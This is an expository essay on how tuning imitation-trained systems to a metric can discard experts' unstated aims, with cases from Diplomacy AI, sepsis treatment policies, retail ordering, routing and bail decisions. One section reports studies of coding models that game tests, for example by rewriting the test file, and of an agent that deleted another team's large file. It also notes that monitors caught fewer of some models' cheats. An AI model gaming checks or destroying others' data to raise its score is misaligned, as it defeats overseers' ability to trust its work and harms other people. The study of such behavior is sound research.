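In the board game Diplomacy, training removed human habits that the score did not preserve. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and almost nobody can win without cooperating. Players cannot talk in the "no-press" version, so people have developed conventions for signalling their intentions through their moves. For *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then tuned it by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. *Mastering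 the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tuned version was stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people.

During training, Bakhtin and colleagues checked how often their programs' most probable moves matched what people had done in about 630 human games kept out of the training data. One program, DNVI, started from a clone of human play and then trained by self-play with nothing to hold it to human conventions. It matched human moves less often as training went on. Another program, Diplodocus, was penalized for departing from the clone (a KL penalty), and it kept predicting human moves well while its results improved.

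The drift hurt performance. In games against a mixed group of programs, where an average player scores about 14%, DNVI scored 15% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. In a separate tournament, where each game had one program and six people, the Diplodocus versions averaged 27% and 26% over 50 games each, while DORA, which trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13%. The standard errors were about four points, so the ranking at the top is uncertain, but DORA's deficit is large. DNVI did not play in the tournament, so the evidence on what retraining does to a clone comes from the games between programs and the tracking of its moves.

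Following human conventions helps a player win when the other players follow them too, but not when the others are copies of that player that have drifted from the conventions in the same way. So whether training for a higher score preserved the conventions depended on the other players in training. Engineers at a plant could make the same mistake by tuning a controller in a simulator where the pump never fails.

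### Coding models that pass the tests

Language models first learn to predict text and code that people wrote, so they roughly imitate many authors. Developers then often tune them by reinforcement learning, and for programming they commonly reward code that passes a set of tests. People who write code to pass a test normally also want the code to work. A model can pass the test without having that aim, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passes, which researchers call reward hacking.

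*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an exercise that makes such cheating easy to count. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its answer and the file that contains the test. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, but they don't use the result in training. An answer that passes the test but fails the check is a cheat. The design imitates a shortcut that other researchers, including MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, had already documented in the training environments of commercial models.

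When Khalifa and colleagues tuned eight models directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The results changed when the models first imitated a stronger one, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept all of o4-mini's attempts that passed the test, which is a common way to clean training data. But the cheats passed too, and they made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples.

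After imitation, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 96%, though Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero and some smaller models stayed below 20%. As cheating spread, some models stopped giving correct answers they could previously find. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, a larger share of cheats generally made cheating start sooner.

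The log in this experiment came from a program, but human records have the same weakness if people took shortcuts in hard cases and the records count those shortcuts as successes. A test of the clone before tuning would have found almost nothing wrong.

Two other studies measured cheating before and after training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had never cheated on a set of coding tasks did so in 49.8% of cases after reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on these tasks rose from 3% before tuning to 38% after.

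Khursheed and colleagues also tried stating the unwritten rule. Before the tuning, they trained versions of the model to follow a short set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. These versions learned to cheat on the coding tasks anyway, and continuing to reward them for following the principles during the tuning did not reduce the cheating. On written tasks unlike the ones used in tuning, they still cheated less than the ordinary model, so some of the earlier training lasted. But automated monitors caught a smaller share of their coding cheats.

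The experiment gives some evidence about whether a model would keep a limit if it had learned the reason for it. One version of the principles justified them only as the model's rules, and another derived them from a deeper value. With both versions, the model learned to cheat when cheating was rewarded. The deeper value was promoting American interests, which is a strange reason not to cheat on a coding test, so a more natural reason might have worked better.

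Studies of finished commercial models can show how common cheating is, but they cannot separate the effect of tuning from the rest of a model's history. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that later saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. These experiments show how a message or an example affects a trained model, but not how often the same model would have cheated before its reinforcement learning.

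The same limit applies to the figures from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. An automated monitor reads each attempt and may miss some cases, so the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat, with results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in the technology news article *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one failure Faisal described, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted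 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which would count as an excellent result if only the space freed were measured.

That is a hidden objective in the same sense as in the reactor log, since an engineer clearing a shared disk would avoid deleting a colleague's work without being told to. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate suggests that a modern commercial model need not lose all such restraint. But the rates reflect both tuning for scores and any training against cheating. Separating the two effects would require running the same 25 scenarios on earlier versions of these models, which only the developers have.

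## What went wrong when treatment policies were learned from hospital records?

Intensive care units keep unusually detailed records. Staff log vital signs, test results and drug doses many times a day, and the hospital knows which patients survived. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) describes research on acute care as the most visible branch of medical reinforcement learning and sepsis as its recurring test case.

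In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors first give fluids through a vein to restore blood pressure. If it stays low, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients who reach this stage, called septic shock, die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about how best to balance the two treatments.

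### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, tried to learn that balance from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, and a clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states of health. At each step their system, the AI Clinician, could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. It received a reward only at the end, 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

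The researchers estimated from the log how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They allowed only actions that doctors had taken fairly often. For the final test, they used 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, counting deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days. The AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and more vasopressor, with patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

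The AI Clinician did not treat any patients in the study. The 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. The method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors treated them as the system would have, and unobserved confounders can bias the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and rose as the gap widened. But patients can receive far more vasopressor than recommended only if doctors give them large doses, which they do mainly for the sickest. Some of this pattern would therefore appear even if the recommendations were useless.

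The reward also left out harms other than death. A patient who survived with permanent organ damage earned the same 100 points as one who recovered fully, so doctors' efforts to prevent such damage could raise the score only if they also prevented deaths.

Komorowski and colleagues did anticipate one hidden objective. Doctors may stop treatment they consider futile, and their later decisions then no longer aim at survival. The researchers removed patients whose treatment appeared to have been stopped for this reason, because their records would have taught the system to make the same choices for others. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours.

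Jeter and colleagues soon questioned the main claim with a 2019 paper, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* The system's developers replied with more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to sepsis records, and the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With few or no examples of very sick patients left untreated, the algorithm could not learn that withholding treatment was worse.

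Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found a bias against aggressive treatment. They traced it to confounding, because the patients who receive the most treatment are also the most likely to die. Limiting a policy to common actions, as the AI Clinician's developers did, helps when the log has no examples of an action, but not when sicker and healthier patients received different actions, even if the log has plenty of examples of each.

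### Higher doses and sudden changes

The AI Clinician picked from dose levels that doctors had used. Some later systems can recommend any dose, which gives them more room to depart from what doctors usually do. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) examined one of these systems in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. It was a policy trained with the DDPG algorithm to improve a score for the patient's condition. They compared its vasopressor doses with those that physicians gave in MIMIC-III, measured in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

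| Vasopressor decision | Physicians | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change of more than 0.75 between steps | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change of more than 0.9 between steps | 1.88% | 20.62% |

A typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2. Almost every dose above 0.75 that the policy recommended was above 0.9, so it was jumping to extreme doses rather than slightly exceeding the physicians' usual range. Sudden changes are dangerous in themselves because they make blood pressure swing. Physicians seldom made them, but the policy did not follow this pattern even though it was visible in the log.

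The figures for high doses are harder to interpret. Physicians sometimes gave them too, and the percentages do not show whether the policy chose high doses for the same patients. The 0.75 threshold comes from research linking higher doses to more deaths, and that link must be partly because sicker patients need more of the drug.

The 21.00% also looks too high to be a share of the same steps. A change of more than 0.75 requires a dose above 0.75 either before or after it. If 7.44% of doses are that high, such changes can make up at most about 15% of steps, or slightly more when records are short. The contrast with physicians still holds if Fang and colleagues counted both columns the same way.

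The comparison was meant to motivate a method for inferring safe limits from records. It does not include a model trained only to imitate the physicians, so it cannot show how much of their restraint disappeared because the policy was maximizing a score and how much because the policy fitted the data badly.

### Comfort care in the log

A model can also keep a treatment pattern that was meant for a different kind of patient. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for this in the records of dying patients. When doctors stop trying to save someone, they may withdraw vasopressors and concentrate on comfort. The patient's lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, is often very high by then. Under guidelines, high lactate is a reason to give more treatment to patients whom doctors are still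 trying to save. MIMIC-III contains both groups but has no label for the goal of care.

Ren and Liao trained two models on these records. The first, MedDT, learned to reproduce the doctors' doses from the patient's condition and the previous doses. The second, HCT-RL, was not given the previous doses. Its training combined imitation with offline RL and gave less weight to common actions. The offline RL included pessimism, which assigns low value to actions that the log does not cover.

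MedDT was better than HCT-RL by ordinary standards. Its average squared error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Its estimated value was also higher, at 65.29 against 63.43, though the gap of 1.86 is slightly less than the sum of their stated uncertainties (1.10 and 0.84).

Ren and Liao then tested the models by changing the patients' recorded measurements and watching how the recommended doses responded. They ran three such audits:

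- In the first, they added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function that they regarded as unimportant for these decisions. MedDT's doses moved by 0.060 on average and HCT-RL's by 0.032. On MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same medical center, the figures were 0.062 and 0.003.
- In the second, they set every patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, from very low to very high, and left all other measurements alone. HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily by about 10%. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly recovered. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT.
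- In the third, they lowered blood pressure, first by itself and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate, which signals a more dangerous kind of collapse. HCT-RL increased vasopressors faster in the dangerous version, while MedDT responded almost identically to both. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT gave the same or lower doses in the dangerous version.

The lactate result is the most worrying, because a doctor who followed MedDT would have given less treatment to patients who needed more. Ren and Liao attribute it to comfort care in the training records. That explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not identify and remove the comfort-care patients and retrain the model to see whether the pattern disappeared. They prepared their data using the AI Clinician's procedure, which excludes many patients whose treatment stopped, but they do not say whether they kept that exclusion.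 If they did, comfort care can explain less of the pattern.

The audit itself may also explain some of it. The log may contain no patient with extremely high lactate for a whole day but otherwise unchanged measurements and doses, so a model's response to such a patient is partly extrapolation. The two models also differ in both their inputs and their training, so the comparison does not show which difference protected HCT-RL.

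The audits use clinical guidelines as the standard of correct behavior, so researchers can find a dangerous response without waiting for patients to be harmed. This works only where the guidelines specify whether to raise or lower the dose. Ren and Liao say that passing the audits would not show that a policy saves lives.

### Patients who were less ill to begin with

MedDT had the better estimated value despite its dangerous response to lactate. Estimated values can also mislead by crediting a policy with outcomes that patients would have had anyway. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found this in records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The decision was which combination of drugs to give to prevent further clots. The reward came mainly from a disability score three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

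With a typical reward, the trained policy appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0069. Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours raised the improvement to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That is still small, since one point on the disability score is worth 0.167, but it looked reliable. A standard check suggested that an unrecorded factor would need to be associated about 18-fold with both treatment and outcome to explain the improvement.

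Rhee then removed each patient's prognosis on arrival from the reward. A separate model predicted the disability score from 743 facts about the patient before treatment, and the new reward counted only the difference between the actual score and this prediction:

$$r = -\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{predicted score}}{6}$$

Suppose one patient has a severe stroke, with a predicted disability score of 4, and ends at 3. Another has a mild stroke, with a predicted score of 1, and ends at 1. The original reward favors the second patient, who is less disabled, but the new reward favors the first, who did better than predicted. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

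If the estimates were exact, this subtraction would not change the improvement. The choice of drug does not affect how ill a patient was on arrival, so the values of the physicians' policy and the trained policy would fall by the same amount. Instead, the improvement fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Some of the original improvement evidently reflected patients' better prospects rather than the policy. The same happened for disability after one year in 35,744 patients, where the improvement fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

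Subtracting the prediction may also remove some real benefit, because doctors choose treatments partly from the same facts that the prediction uses. Rhee puts this loss at no more than about 27%, which would still leave a very small improvement. The estimates also depend heavily on which parts of the outcome are adjusted. Adjusting only the disability score took the improvement from 0.0101 to −0.0065, and adjusting the early penalty as well brought it back up to 0.0025. The 95% interval for that last figure is −0.002 to 0.007, so a slight advantage remains possible.

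Large gains were also unlikely with stroke drugs. Most patients at these hospitals already received the care that guidelines recommend, and 98.3% of the recorded information did not change between the two decision points, so a sequential method had little to work with. We can therefore infer little from this result about how much sepsis treatment could improve, but it does cast doubt on the evidence for earlier systems. Rhee checked three widely cited papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and none reported adjusting the reward for prognosis.

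### How much depends on the choice of reward

A research team has to choose a reward and an evaluation method before it can report any improvement. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, measured how much these choices matter for sepsis. They compared ten policies on nine measures in 13 groups of patients, using three rewards. Five training runs for each combination gave 17,550 evaluations.

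One reward counted only survival, like the AI Clinician's. Another added points for improvements in organ function and lactate, and the third was based on a general warning score that hospitals use to spot patients in danger. Four of the policies came from offline RL algorithms and one imitated the doctors. The other five followed deliberately naive rules, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum.

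The naive policies should have lost every comparison, but some of them won. With the warning-score reward and the type of evaluation used for the AI Clinician, random dosing scored −3.84, better than the −4.39 for the doctors' actual treatment. Another common evaluation method ranked always giving the maximum dose second out of ten policies. The same methods produced the evidence that trained policies beat doctors, and a trained policy's mistakes are much harder to see than those of a policy that always gives the maximum dose.

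The best algorithm also changed with the reward. DQN won most often when the reward was the warning score, and CQL when it was survival alone. With the reward for organ function, every offline RL policy won less often than the model that imitated doctors. DQN's success is especially hard to trust because its doses rarely matched the doctors'.

Each of the three rewards is a reasonable partial description of a doctor's aims, yet they favor different policies. A good score under one reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept what doctors care about. Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the specification and don't yet know which policy is best. Zhao also warns against expressing absolute medical limits as large penalties, since a policy can still break a limit if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

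### The case for learning from records

Sepsis treatment varies widely between doctors, and Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that poor decisions worsen outcomes, so some of the habits in these logs are probably worth dropping. Because of this variation, the logs also contain different treatments for broadly similar patients, which a learning algorithm needs.

Some results were positive. In one group of patients whose risk of death was falling quickly, Luo and colleagues found that CQL beat imitation on nearly every measure. It scored −1.90 with the warning-score reward, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors, and it matched the doctors' choices slightly more often than the imitator did. Ren and Liao's audits of HCT-RL also show that a policy trained partly by offline RL can move doses in the direction guidelines recommend.

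The largest recent claim comes from *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), whose system had an estimated mortality on MIMIC-III 78% lower than the doctors' and a reward 51% higher. The system keeps both the treatments and the resulting patient states within the range the log covers. It also has explicit safety limits based on medical knowledge, which directly address any hidden constraint that someone can state.

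A 78% reduction in deaths would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues noted in 2018 that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed to reduce deaths. Yan and colleagues estimated their figure from old records, and given Rhee's and Luo's findings, an error in the estimate seems more likely than a treatment policy that prevents so many deaths.

Only prospective studies can settle the matter, and Zhao's review found few of them. Researchers often randomize which health messages people receive on their phones, which is much less risky than randomizing sepsis treatment, but they usually measure short-term behavior rather than lasting health.

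As an intermediate step, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model's advice on doctors, using written cases. The model uses the records of similar patients to estimate the risk of death under 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest estimated risk. On the records of 6,928 patients kept out of training, its recommendations had an estimated value 2.97 points higher than that of the treating doctors' decisions.

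The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. For patients whose reasonable treatment options differed widely, the model scored 1.43 points below the doctors. That gap could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. Severity alone did not explain the drop, because the model did about as well for very ill patients as for others. Doctors rely most on judgment in complex cases, so logs of those cases are likely to omit the most information.

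In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for complex cases, and a panel of five experts had rated every option beforehand. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away.

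## Are experts' departures from a metric good judgment or error?

When the sepsis model gave poor advice, many physicians did better by departing from it slightly. People who work with software recommendations every day also depart from them. Tuning a model to the software's metric can remove good departures along with bad ones, so it matters how many are worth keeping.

### A cost the ordering system ignored

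Many supermarkets use software that proposes how much of each product to order, which store managers can change. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five stores of one chain. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. A system that minimizes inventory costs would penalize this, because goods that arrive early spend longer in stock.

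The analysis suggested that the managers were allowing for the work of handling deliveries inside the store and the chance to sell more by keeping products on the shelf more reliably, both of which the system ignored. Their changes depended on product features such as shelf space and the size of a case compared with average demand. That makes sense if handling was the reason, since staff have to store any part of a case that doesn't fit on the shelf and handle it a second time. A manager who was only following habit would have less reason to treat large cases differently.

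The reactor log has no such variation, so it can't be used to distinguish a concern for purity from habit. The supermarket data covered thousands of products, and the researchers knew which ones were awkward to handle. They used the managers' behavior to build a method for correcting the system's proposals, and this method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average days of inventory. The managers had a sensible aim that the system lacked, but they pursued it imperfectly.

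### Learning what delivery drivers prefer

Route-planning software usually minimizes time or distance. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) explains that experienced drivers often choose other routes because they know where to park and which streets are narrow or slow. In 2021 Amazon ran a competition to capture this knowledge. It released 6,112 routes that experienced drivers had taken in five American metropolitan areas and asked for programs to put new sets of stops in the order a driver would choose. It scored the programs on another 3,072 routes. The score rises with the difference between the program's order and the driver's, and with the travel time between the stops that are out of place, so lower is better.

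Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues later tackled the same task with inverse optimization. Ordinary optimization starts from known costs and finds the best route. Inverse optimization starts from the routes people chose and looks for costs that would make those routes the best ones. The method assumes that a driver picks the route $x$ with the lowest total cost

$$C_\theta(x) = \sum_{i,j} (\theta_{ij} + M_{ij})\,x_{ij},$$

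where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the route goes directly from place $i$ to place $j$ and 0 if it does not. The computer learns the costs $\theta_{ij}$, and the researchers can add penalties $M_{ij}$ by hand. Learning means reducing the following loss, averaged over the recorded routes $\hat{x}$:

$$\ell_\theta(\hat{x}) = C_\theta(\hat{x}) - \min_x \left[\,C_\theta(x) - \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_1\right].$$

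The last term counts the links on which two routes differ. At each step, the computer finds an alternative route that has a low total cost under the current link costs but differs from the driver's route. It then lowers the costs of links that only the driver used and raises the costs of links that only the alternative used. The loss reaches zero when the driver's route has a lower total cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the number of links on which they differ.

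Amazon had blurred the customers' locations to protect their privacy, so the researchers learned costs between zones, the company's own planning areas, instead of between individual stops. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting another, and about 85% of consecutive stops were in the same zone. A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th against the 48 finalists. A version with a better training procedure and added penalties based on patterns the researchers had noticed in the routes scored 0.0302, which would have placed second.

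The method learns what drivers prefer but not why. A learned preference for going from one zone to another could mean that the second has good parking, or just that drivers are used to going there next. Some test routes included zones missing from the training routes, and for these the method had to use straight-line distance. A driver's reason, such as avoiding narrow streets, would still apply in those zones.

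The competition's organizers also assumed that the drivers were skilled. Entries scored higher the more closely they matched the drivers' routes, including any bad habits, so a good score does not show that those routes were better than the shortest ones. Some of the zone pattern may also come from how Amazon organizes deliveries.

### Ordering less after selling out

A second supermarket study, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, found a departure that looks like a plain mistake. It used data on perishable products from an upmarket European chain whose staff could also change the software's proposals. Staff ordered less than the software proposed 20.7% of the time (410 of 1,982 cases) when a product had run out in the previous week, compared with 14.6% (1,370 of 9,361) when it had not. They were also less likely to order more than it proposed after a product had run out.

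The researchers attribute this to censorship bias, the habit of treating sales as demand. Suppose 30 customers want a punnet of strawberries one day, but the store has only 20 and sells out by early afternoon. Good software extends the morning's rate of sales and proposes stocking about 30. A manager who remembers selling 20 thinks the proposal is too high and cuts it, so the strawberries run out again.

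The study compared censorship bias with anchoring, which here means staying close to the usual order size. Anchoring better predicted reduced orders, but reductions consistent with censorship bias raised the risk of another stockout more. In a simulation on additional data, blocking reductions after a recent stockout prevented some of the stockouts that such reductions caused and increased inventory costs only slightly.

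Judging these managers by stockouts alone would be unfair, because a manager who wants to waste less food will order less and run out more often. The inventory costs in the simulation therefore matter. The timing of the order cuts also counts against the managers. A general dislike of waste would lead them to cut orders in ordinary weeks too, and does not obviously explain why they cut more often just after a product had sold out.

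### Omitted payoffs in bail decisions

The most thorough attempts to tell hidden objectives from mistakes use court records. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and whose cases required a pretrial release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of a missed court date, which makes bail an unusually good place to test a single metric.

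The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the model's riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing defendants with the lowest predicted risk first reduced missed court dates by about 25% while releasing as many people as the judges did. The same rule could instead reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without increasing missed court dates.

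Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court (the selective labels problem), so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They then assumed, as an extreme case, that every defendant detained by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court. The reduction in missed court dates was still 58% of the original estimate.

Another check, which needed no invented outcomes, compared strict and lenient judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. The additional defendants whom stricter judges detained came from the whole range of predicted risk. If the judges had differed only in how much risk they would accept, those defendants would have been the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. The stricter judges' detention rate was 13 percentage points higher than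 that of the most lenient fifth, and they had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Detaining defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 6.3 points.

These comparisons evaluate judges on only one outcome. If the judges were also pursuing others, the comparisons have omitted-payoff bias. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, while another has chances of 30% and 10%. A judge who detains only the second defendant looks mistaken if we count only missed court dates. But if the judge considers a violent crime 20 times as bad as a missed date, the expected harms are equivalent to 0.6 and 2.3 missed dates, so the judge chose correctly.

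Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked the other aims they could measure:

- **Other crimes.** Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A rule that does better on every outcome in a list is better however a judge weights the items in it.
- **Race.** The share of Black and Hispanic people among those detained was 88.9% under the judges and 90.1% under the model. Holding the model to the judges' numbers for each group cost almost none of its advantage.
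- **Jail space.** A judge might have released risky people only because the jail was full. Making the model match the city's release rate in each three-month period gave similar results.

The data did not include jobs or family circumstances, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in which Philadelphia randomly gave eight of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

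That inference is weak, because a recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the judge. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges worrying about blame, since they would be blamed less for a mistake if an official tool had recommended it. Avoiding blame is itself a hidden objective, and it would make judges follow guidelines even if their own predictions were good.

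There is similar evidence from elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

Kleinberg and colleagues also chose bail because the metric omits few of the outcomes that matter to judges there. They warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't record. Most expert work probably resembles sentencing more than bail. New York's bail law specified the one outcome judges were supposed to consider, while a plant operator's job description rarely specifies a single outcome.

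### When a clone beats the expert

Kleinberg and colleagues also cloned the bail judges' behavior by training a second model to predict whether judges would release a defendant, without data on who later missed court. Detaining people in the order this clone predicted worked better than the judges' actual decisions, achieving roughly half of the improvement that came from predicting missed court dates directly. Clones of individual judges also did better than the actual judges.

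The judges could see and question the defendant, so they had more information than the clone. If they had used it well, the clone should have done worse than they did. It didn't, so what the clone left out was apparently mostly noise, such as the effect of a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance. But the comparison counts only missed court dates, so showing mercy to a defendant with a sick child would also look like noise.

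Averages of this kind can hide a skilled minority. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a risk score and a recommendation they could override. For each judge, they compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among released defendants with the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Holding the share constant avoids counting a judge as less accurate simply for being more lenient than the algorithm.

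The study estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. It also estimated that 69% did worse than choosing at random whom to release, though that figure had a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. The difference is only slightly larger than the second figure's standard error of 1.0 percentage point, but careful selection should have made misconduct clearly lower among the people judges released.

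The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often. In a survey, they gave more importance than the less accurate judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

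Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. The accurate judges did better than this model and the others did worse. Cloning the accurate judges would therefore discard useful judgment, while cloning the others would remove errors. An organization that pools all its experts' decisions into one log cannot tell which effect it is getting.

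The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the study treats that as their aim. Its results were similar within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, so leniency toward one of those groups is unlikely to explain them. But if judges' aims varied from case to case for unrecorded reasons, that variation could still look like poor prediction.

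### What it takes to prove a mistake

Rambachan worked out what a researcher must assume to call a judge's decisions mistaken without knowing the judge's preferences. The researcher must assume that some recorded facts, perhaps a history of missed court dates, affect only the judge's prediction and not how much the judge minds each kind of error. The researcher also needs some limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been.

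If either assumption is missing, the judge's decisions can always be explained without error. If the judge's preferences can depend on every recorded fact, the judge may have a different threshold for every type of defendant, so comparing decisions across types can't reveal a mistake. If there is no limit on the risk of detained defendants, the judge may have had perfect private information and detained exactly those who would have fled.

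With both assumptions, the test is simple. Let $x_0$ be the facts that may affect the judge's preferences, such as race and age, and let $x_1$ be the other recorded facts. A judge who predicts well has some threshold of risk for each $x_0$ and releases people below it. Every group of released defendants then has an average risk no higher than the threshold, and every detained group has an average risk no lower. For each $x_0$, this requires

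$$\max_{x_1} P(\text{miss} \mid \text{released}, x_0, x_1) \;\le\; \min_{x_1} \overline{P}(\text{miss} \mid \text{detained}, x_0, x_1),$$

where $\overline{P}$ is the highest rate that the evidence allows.

Lenient judges' decisions provide that upper limit. Suppose these judges release 90% of a group of defendants, and 18% of the whole group are released and miss court. Even if the detained 10% would all have missed court too, at most 28% of the group would miss court if everyone were released. Now suppose a strict judge releases 70% of a comparable group, and 10% of that group are released and miss court. The detainees who would have missed court then make up at most 18% of the group. Since the strict judge detains 30% of the group, at most 60% of those detainees would have missed court.

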